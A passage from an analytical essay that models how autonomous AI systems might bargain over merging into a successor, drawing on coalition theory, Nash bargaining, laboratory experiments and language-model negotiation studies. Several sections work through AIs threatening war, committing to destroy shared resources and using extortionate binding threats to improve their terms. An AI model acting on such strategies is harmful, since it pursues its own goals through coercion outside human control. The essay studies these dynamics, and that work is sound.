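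The robot starts with equal weights and sees a red cake. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, halving it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 1.5, so Alice gets the cake. When two people share the same beliefs, their weights are always multiplied by the same number, so the ratio between them never changes, which is Harsanyi's result.

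Even a small difference in forecasting skill can matter a lot over time. Suppose that a certain kind of event happens 60 percent of the time. One founder predicts this correctly, while the other insists on 50 percent. After 100 opportunities, of which 60 turn out as events, the weights have shifted in the better forecaster's favour by a factor of

(0.6/0.5)⁶⁰ × (0.4/0.5)⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5

A founder that began with a weight of 0.4 would then have about 0.83. An outsider who knew the original weights, and any proportion between them and the founders' power, would still know very little about whose goals the successor now served.

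This also answers the objection from Dai's locked-safe example, in which two AIs refused to merge because a successor with averaged beliefs would try neither combination. A successor built as Critch and Russell describe could try both, spending a dollar from each founder, and use the contents for the goal of whichever founder was right. Each founder would expect 2.7, the same as if it acted alone.

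The result depends on lasting disagreement. Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own. AIs that shared all their evidence might disagree much less than people do, and then the weights would hardly move. But they might well disagree about questions with little evidence, such as which of them would have ended up more powerful. If each was confident of its own prospects, both would favour a deal that gave more to whichever turned out to be right. The successor would then shift resources towards the goal of the founder that would have become stronger. To an observer, this would look like a coalition renegotiating after an election, even though neither founder could leave or had asked for more.

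Such bets need binding commitment. If Alice and Bob could each insist on half the cake after seeing its colour, the loser would always do so. Both would then get 20 and lose the extra 7 that each expected from the bet. Critch and Russell likewise note that contracts help only if the parties remain willing to honour them after the bets are settled. They leave the case in which the parties keep some control over the shared system for later research. Coalition parties always keep such control, so they can't make large bets like this with each other.

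### Incomplete agreements

All of this assumes that the founders can write down what they want in every situation that might arise, which coalition parties can't do. When the Social Democrats and the Independence Party agreed on their platform in 2007, they had no plan for what each would get if the banking system collapsed. Parties deal with such surprises by renegotiating, leaving the coalition, or letting the responsible minister decide.

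The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart made this last option the basis of a theory of ownership in 1986. No contract can cover everything, and they argued that ownership is the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A ministry gives a party a similar right. For example, the environment minister decides how to respond to a kind of pollution that nobody had heard of when the coalition formed. This gives parties a further reason to want ministries, one that would apply even if they trusted each other's promises completely.

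A compromise utility function can have gaps of the same kind. Suppose the thumbtack AI has a weight of 0.6 and the paperclip AI 0.4, both have linear utilities, and the two products use equal amounts of metal. The successor therefore makes only thumbtacks. Then it discovers how to make microscopic paperclips with a thousandth of the metal. They have the right shape but are far too small to hold paper. If they count as paperclips, each unit of metal adds 0.4 × 1,000 = 400 to the compromise function as paperclips and only 0.6 as thumbtacks, so the successor switches entirely to paperclips. The definition of a paperclip then matters more than the weights the founders negotiated.

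Someone has to decide how the founders' goals apply in unclear cases. If the successor decides, the outcome depends on how its builders taught it to interpret such cases, so the founders would have to bargain over that too. If parts of the founders' own neural networks represented their goals in the successor, they would always produce a number for a new object, but that number may be close to arbitrary when the object is unlike anything the networks have processed before.

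The founders could also keep copies of themselves to consult, which no political party can do. But a copy that knew what was at stake would give whatever answer helped its own goal. The successor could try to hide the consequences and ask only what the copy had meant by "paperclip", though a clever copy might guess the reason for the question. If the copies could block decisions, they would regain bargaining power and could use it to renegotiate the terms of the merger.

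## Bargaining power without a parliament

Whether a party is pivotal depends on the majority threshold, because a coalition with 51 percent of the seats controls every ministry, while one with 49 percent may control none. AIs that might fight each other have no such threshold, so each AI's claim would depend on what it could win or destroy if they failed to merge.

### Power without a threshold

Suppose three AIs hold 45, 35 and 20 percent of the total power. If they settled disputes by majority vote, any two could outvote the third, so all three would be equally pivotal. If they instead fought a war and each side's chance of winning equaled its share of the total power, the largest AI would win 65 percent of the time with the smallest as its ally and 80 percent of the time with the middle one. In war, unlike in a vote, a larger ally helps even when a smaller one would already give the alliance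 a majority. So an AI's size could matter in a merger even without voters or campaigns.

War may reward strength more steeply than this. Models of conflict often raise each side's strength to some exponent before comparing them. If the exponent is 2, an AI with 60 percent of the power beats a single rival 69 percent of the time, and if it is 10, it wins 98 percent of the time. But even with an exponent of 10, an AI with 51 percent of the power wins only about 60 percent of the time. The chance of winning still doesn't jump at one half of the power, although an AI's share of the computers or money may be a poor guide to that chance.

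### One war and four ways to avoid it

Suppose AI A would win a war against AI B with probability 0.9, and war would destroy 20 percent of what they are fighting over. If their utilities are linear in the stake, A expects 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from war and B expects 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Peace saves the remaining 0.2, and the AIs have to decide who gets it.

| Rule | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Split the saving equally | 0.82 | 0.18 |
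| Split the stake evenly, unless one side would rather fight | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Let A make a final offer | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Divide by the chance of winning | 0.90 | 0.10 |

All four divisions leave both AIs at least as well off as they would be after a war, and A's chance of winning is the same in every row. Yet B's share ranges from 8 to 28 percent.

Splitting the saving equally is the Nash bargaining solution. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash listed four conditions for a reasonable bargain: it wastes nothing, it treats bargainers in identical positions alike, it doesn't depend on the units of utility, and it doesn't change if an option that nobody chose disappears. The only rule that satisfies all four is to maximise the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. If A gets x, the product is (x − 0.72) × (0.92 − x), which is largest at x = 0.82.

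Under the exit-option rule, the two sides split evenly unless one of them would do better by leaving. A would, because 0.72 from war is better than 0.5. B therefore has to match 0.72, but it has no reason to offer more, since A has no better alternative. This leaves B with 0.28, the same as it would get if it could make a final offer itself. When A makes the final offer, B gets only what it expects from war, or in practice slightly more, so that it prefers to accept.

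In Scott Alexander's story about paperclips and thumbtacks, the two sides divide the saving in proportion to their chances of winning a war. This gives A nine tenths of the saving, a share that the threat of war alone can't justify.

Under two of the rules, B's share is larger than its 10 percent chance of winning, which looks like the small-party bonus. Here the bonus comes from the damage that war would do, and the next table shows how B's share changes with that damage.

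| Part of the stake that war destroys | Saving split equally | Exit-option rule | Final offer by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.12 | 0.145 | 0.095 |
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The bonus shrinks as war becomes less destructive and disappears if war destroys nothing. But if A makes the final offer, B will accept less to avoid a more destructive war.

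The equal split can also imitate the usual description of coalition governments. If war destroys a fraction d of the stake, each AI gets

(1 − d) × its chance of winning + d/2

So if war would destroy a quarter of the stake, the AIs divide three quarters of it by strength and one quarter equally. Bormann and colleagues estimate almost the same split among coalition parties in postwar Western Europe, with seats in place of strength. The match shows that the threat of war could produce a similar split without ministries or voters. It doesn't predict how AIs would divide the stake, because nobody knows how destructive a war between them would be.

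All these figures assume linear utility. If both AIs' utilities rose with the square root of resources, a gamble would be worth less to them than its average payoff. B's one-in-ten chance of victory would be worth only 0.8 percent of the stake, and the Nash solution would give B about 14.5 percent instead of 18. Diminishing returns can therefore hurt a weak AI while it bargains, even though they make the division more moderate once the weights are fixed. (The figures are also shares of the stake, and the AIs would still have to find weights that produced them.)

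### What happens while they talk

The choice between the Nash solution and the exit-option rule depends on how a war might start. If long negotiations could collapse into war at any moment, even if neither side wanted it, both sides have to consider that they might end up with 0.72 and 0.08, and it makes sense to split what they save by avoiding war. If war starts only when one side chooses it, A's threat matters only if A would prefer war to more bargaining. The even split then reflects that delay hurts both sides equally.

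However, AIs would probably own something while they waited. Suppose that living separately in peace gives A 0.6 and B 0.3, with the last 0.1 lost through duplicated effort. If they split the gain from merging equally, A gets 0.65 and B gets 0.35. But A expects 0.72 from war, so B has to raise A's share to that amount. If A had only a 70 percent chance of winning, it would expect 0.56 from war, less than the 0.6 it gets in peace. Its threat to fight would then not be credible, and its military advantage wouldn't improve its terms.

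### The advantage of making the offer

In 1989, David Baron and John Ferejohn published what became the standard model of bargaining in parliaments. Three players divide a dollar by majority vote. One player, chosen at random, proposes a division, and the others accept or reject it. If the proposal fails, the next proposer is chosen at random, and so on.

Suppose the players are patient and have equal chances of being chosen. If a proposal fails, each of them can expect a third of the dollar on average from the next round. The proposer needs only one more vote, so it offers a third to one player, nothing to the other, and keeps two thirds. For a group of n players, where n is odd, the model predicts

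proposer's share = 1 − (δ/n) × (n − 1)/2

where δ is the fraction of its value that the prize keeps after each failed round. With five patient players, the proposer keeps 60 percent. The prediction assumes that players ignore what happened in earlier rounds. Without that assumption, patient players could sustain any division at all.

The proposer's advantage comes largely from being able to leave someone out. If all three players had to agree, the proposer would have to offer each of the others a third of the dollar and would keep only a third. Two patient players who both had to agree would split the dollar evenly. So under this model, an AI has little reason to expect a reward for drafting a merger unless it can exclude a rival or delay would greatly reduce the value of the deal.

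Real formateurs don't get two thirds of the ministries either. In *Bargaining in n-party legislatures over government formation*, Laver, de Marchi and Mutlu look at parliaments where only three parties had any bargaining power, as in the model, and find that formateurs got no more ministries than other parties of the same size.

Battaglini (2019) offers an explanation in *Coalition Formation in Legislative Bargaining*. In his model, the formateur picks a coalition and bargains with its members, but may switch to another coalition at any time. The talks may also collapse, and someone else may then become formateur. When offers follow one another quickly, each member gets its disagreement payoff plus an equal share of the rest, as in the Nash solution.

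A simplified example shows why the freedom to switch partners doesn't get the formateur a larger share of a coalition's value. Suppose a coalition with party B would be worth 100 to its members and one with party C would be worth 90, and nobody gets anything without a deal. With an equal split, the formateur can expect 50 from B or 45 from C. It might threaten to go to C unless B gives it 70, but B can ignore the threat, because switching would leave the formateur with only 45. The formateur still gains from choosing its partner, since it can take the 50 from B instead of the 45 from C.

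An AI that could bind itself wouldn't have this problem. If it made an unbreakable promise to go to C unless B gave it 70, B would have to choose between 30 and nothing. Formateurs might do much better among AIs than in postwar Western Europe because AIs could make commitments that parties can't.

Battaglini also considers using a lottery to decide who makes each offer within the coalition. The members then share the remainder in proportion to their chances of being chosen. In the war example, this would produce Alexander's 90/10 division if A had a 90% chance of making each offer. But being likely to win a war doesn't give an AI the right to make most of the offers.

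### Laboratory bargaining

Researchers can have people divide money in an experiment with no electorate, parties or later elections. They can also change how many votes each person has without changing anyone's pivotality, which rarely happens as cleanly in real elections.

*Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2004) reports two such experiments. In one, three people used Baron and Ferejohn's procedure to divide $30. In some sessions each had 33 votes, and in others two had 45 votes and the third had 9. Either way, any two people could form a majority. Each session had ten rounds with changing groups, so players had little chance to build a reputation. Players received their earnings from one round chosen at random.

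The other experiment used a procedure from Massimo Morelli's model, in which players take turns saying how much they want for themselves. Once a majority's demands fit within the $50 available, its members can close the deal. The model predicts that two partners will split the money equally, however many votes each has. In some groups, two players had two votes each and the third had one. In half of these sessions, the players with two votes could keep only half of what they won, as though they had to share it with another party member.

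The table gives the results for experienced players in coalitions of two.

| Game and share measured | Gamson's law | Bargaining model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals, equal votes: share of the proposer | 50% | 67% | 55% |
| Proposals, 45 votes to 9: share of a proposer with 45 votes | 83% | 67% | 58% |
| Demands, full pay: share of the player with one vote | 33% | 50% | 49% |
| Demands, two-vote players keep half: share of the player with one vote | 33% | 50% | 46% |

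Proposers with 45 votes offered about as much to partners with 9 votes as to partners with 45. This is evidence against the idea that people naturally divide things in proportion to the votes they bring.

Proportionality had some appeal when the larger players had to share their winnings. Inexperienced players with one vote then got only 42 percent, and more than half of them got shares closer to Gamson's prediction than to an equal split. The effect faded with practice, and in the last five rounds nobody's share was closer to Gamson's prediction. Perhaps people start out thinking that each vote should earn the same amount, and then the player with one vote learns that the others need it just as much. An AI negotiating for thousands of copies might make the same appeal to fairness, but it probably wouldn't persuade a rival for long.

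Fréchette and colleagues pooled the equal-vote demand games with those in which two-vote players kept half, then ran the kind of regression that researchers use to study cabinets. The slope on seat share was 0.58, which looks like moderately good support for Gamson's law. Part of the reason is that coalitions sometimes included all three players. Each member of a larger coalition contributes a smaller share of its votes and gets a smaller share of the money, even if votes have no effect on how the members divide it. When they also took account of Gamson's prediction that proposers choose the partner with the fewest votes, the slope fell to 0.16. A similar problem could inflate the estimates for real coalitions, though it can't explain why two governing parties of different sizes divide ministries unequally.

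Experimental results on the effect of votes differ. Diermeier and Morton's *Experiments in Majoritarian Bargaining* (2005) also had three players with weighted votes, but ended the game after five rounds. They found that proposers gave away more than the Baron–Ferejohn model predicts and that a simple equal-sharing rule accounted for many of the deals. *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol, and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* (2005), the companion paper by Fréchette and colleagues, describes the shares in Diermeier and Morton's experiment as proportional to votes or more equal than proportional, unlike its own results.

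*The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2020) pools comparable data from experiments on the Baron–Ferejohn model up to 2018. The next table compares the average share that proposers requested for themselves with the model's predictions, which depend on how fast the prize shrinks.

| Group size | Predicted, no communication | Observed, no communication | Predicted, with communication | Observed, with communication |
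|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67–83% | 49–56% | 67% | 61% |
| 5 | 60–68% | 40–42% | 68% | 56% |
| 7 (one study) | 78% | 26% | Not tested | Not tested |

Proposers ask for more than an equal share, but much less than the model predicts they could get. Their restraint is reasonable, because people often reject stingy offers and then retaliate against the proposer in the next round. Letting players talk before the proposal brings the results closer to the prediction, possibly because players use their messages to get someone else excluded, as they did in one experiment in the review.

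Proposers with more votes also asked for more, even when the votes gave them no extra bargaining power. Baranski and Morton call this an illusion of power. It weakened with experience, and at the estimated rate would disappear after about 21 games. In their working paper, they found little support for the model's exact predictions about proposers, but in the abstract of the published version (2021), they describe the outcomes more favorably, as qualitatively in line with the model.

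Two experiments in the review come closer to a merger than most. In one, from 2016, the players created the money themselves by investing in a common fund, which the experimenter doubled. They often divided it in proportion to their investments, so people do seem to reward contributions that make the prize larger, which extra votes don't do. In the other, from 2018, the players had different disagreement payoffs. When everyone had to agree, proposers offered more to players with higher disagreement payoffs. When a majority was enough, those players were less likely to be in the winning coalition, presumably because proposers would have had to offer them more.

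Two AIs would merge only if both agreed, and they would pool their resources to make something larger. These two experiments are therefore a better guide to a merger than the voting games, and they suggest that both disagreement payoffs and contributions would matter. But human ideas of fairness affect the results, and AIs may not share those ideas. In a 2015 experiment, teams acting as a single player followed the Baron–Ferejohn model more closely than individuals did, so more calculating bargainers might give away less.

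### Language models in coalition games

Researchers have begun to put language models in similar games. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of one model represent three groups and told each copy to get the best payoff for its own group. One copy chose the plan to put to a vote, and if the plan failed, each group got a fallback payoff.

Ali used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compare majority rule with unanimity in 12 games where the groups' interests conflicted but exactly one plan would benefit everyone. Majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, and each of those 15 left one group worse off than its fallback. Unanimity passed two, and both benefited everyone. The veto protected whichever group would have lost out, but most negotiations under unanimity ended without a deal.

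Ali then ran 60 simpler games with a Qwen model that required unanimous agreement. In one, the three groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points if they failed to agree. The second group asked for a plan that would give them 51, 58 and 60. The first group's representative proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71, and the second group vetoed it. Another available plan would have given the first group 57 points and still left every group better off than no agreement.

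This was typical. In all 60 games, the group at risk asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but the proposer offered one in only six. Two of the four available plans would have benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one in about 30 games. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, it offered one that benefited everyone in 31 of the 60 games. All 31 passed, and the losing group vetoed every offer that would have harmed it.

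The proposers tried for the largest payoff even though they needed everyone's consent. They only lost some points in the game, but AIs that made the same mistake while negotiating a merger might end up at war. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may well avoid it. Ali also notes that each study used a single model in all three roles, with a short menu of plans and one final offer. The games didn't vary what each group contributed, so they don't test whether language models would reward contributions.

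Other recent work is less directly relevant. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) simulates Belgian coalition talks and compares the resulting agreement with the one the real parties adopted. Its agents are trained to behave like particular parties, so even a perfectly proportional division would reveal little about AIs pursuing their own goals. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) gives a formal framework for studying how language models choose which group to join, and describes the subject as conspicuously absent from earlier research.

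*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 2,160 negotiations between buyers and suppliers played by nine models. It warns that the division of the gains reflects the models' behaviour under its particular prompts, not a built-in bargaining tendency. The same caution applies to Ali's proposers, which might have been less greedy under different instructions. It would be more informative to have language models play the game with 45, 45 and 9 votes and check whether they, too, learn to ignore the votes.

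### Committing first

Binding commitment makes a merger possible, but it also lets an AI replace negotiation with a final offer. In the war example, A could bind itself to fight unless it got just under 0.92, and B would do best to accept. If B committed first, it could demand just under 0.28, and A would do best to accept the rest. Whichever AI commits first gets almost all of the 0.2 that peace saves, and the tactic works equally well for the weaker AI.

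If two AIs each commit to a large demand before seeing what the other has done, their demands can add up to more than the stake, and they fight. Suppose the stake is a saving of 0.20 from avoiding war, and each AI can either stay flexible or bind itself to demand 0.19. If only one commits, it gets 0.19 and the other gets 0.01. If neither does, each gets 0.10. If both do, they get none of the saving. When the AIs have no way to agree on who yields, in equilibrium each commits with probability 0.9, and they fight 81 percent of the time. If each could demand only 0.15, they would commit half the time and fight 25 percent of the time. Larger demands therefore make war more likely, and the AIs gain almost nothing from them on average.

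Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, called this a commitment race in 2019. Each side wants to bind itself before the other does, possibly before it has thought carefully about what to demand. A race could also waste resources. In *Multilateral Bargaining with Proposer Selection Contest*, Kim and Kim (2020) had people compete for the right to make the proposal. Participants spent too much on winning it, even though proposers got less than theory predicts.

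A commitment works only if the other side knows about it and can verify it. This takes time, so perhaps neither AI could get far enough ahead to exploit the other. AIs that read each other's code could also make conditional commitments, such as splitting the saving equally with any partner that would do the same. But they would need compatible definitions of an equal split, and the exit-option rule and the Nash solution give different ones.

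Another reply is to reject unfair offers just often enough that the other side gains nothing by making them, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested in 2013. Suppose B considers 0.18 fair, A offers 0.08, and B accepts half the time. A gets 0.92 when B accepts and 0.72 when B refuses, for an average of 0.82, the same as it would have got from a fair offer. By the same principle, B can accept an offer of 0.13 two thirds of the time. If B accepted slightly less often in either case, A would do worse than with a fair offer.

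This resembles how people reject stingy offers in laboratory experiments, and it keeps some chance of agreement when the two sides disagree about fairness. However, B has to be bound to the rule, or A has to at least believe that it is, because once A has offered 0.13, B would do better to accept than to fight for an expected 0.08. The rule can still lead to war if A binds itself to a greedy offer before learning of it.

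### Threats that change the disagreement point

An AI can also improve its terms by making disagreement worse for its partner. If the two split the saving equally, B's share is

½ × (1 − A's payoff from war + B's payoff from war)

B therefore benefits from any threat that would hurt A more than it hurts B. Suppose B could destroy the whole stake if they failed to agree. Both disagreement payoffs would fall to zero, and B's share would rise from 0.18 to 0.5. Nash extended his theory in 1953 to bargainers who choose their threats in advance. The extension assumes that each side is bound to carry out its threat if talks fail.

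Without binding commitment, A could ignore B's threat, because B would rather fight an ordinary war and expect 0.08 than destroy everything and get nothing. Coalition parties can also threaten actions that would hurt themselves, such as an early election, but no party can destroy everything its partner values. Binding commitments could therefore make AIs' disagreement points much worse than parties', and much less closely related to their ordinary strength.

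One answer is for each AI to ignore threats when it works out what the other deserves. It could set the disagreement point at what would happen if neither side hoped to influence the other. In the earlier example, A has 0.6 in peace and expects 0.72 from war, so it would attack even if B could never make concessions, and its demand for 0.72 isn't a mere threat. If A already had 0.8 in peace, war would leave it worse off, so B could disregard its threat of war.

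Self-defence is harder to distinguish from extortion when the same weapon can serve both purposes. Suppose B promises to destroy the stake only if A attacks. This would remove A's exit option, so they would split the gains from merging equally and B would get 0.35 instead of 0.28. If B instead promised to destroy the stake unless A accepted a merger on B's terms, it could demand nearly everything. An AI that refused to reward any threat would have to reject both, though most people would call the first self-defence.

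Human negotiators often refuse to give in to threats because they don't want to encourage more of them. An AI negotiating its last merger has no such reason, since nobody will threaten it again. To resist threats, it would have to commit to ignoring them before it received one, and then convince its partner that it had made that commitment.
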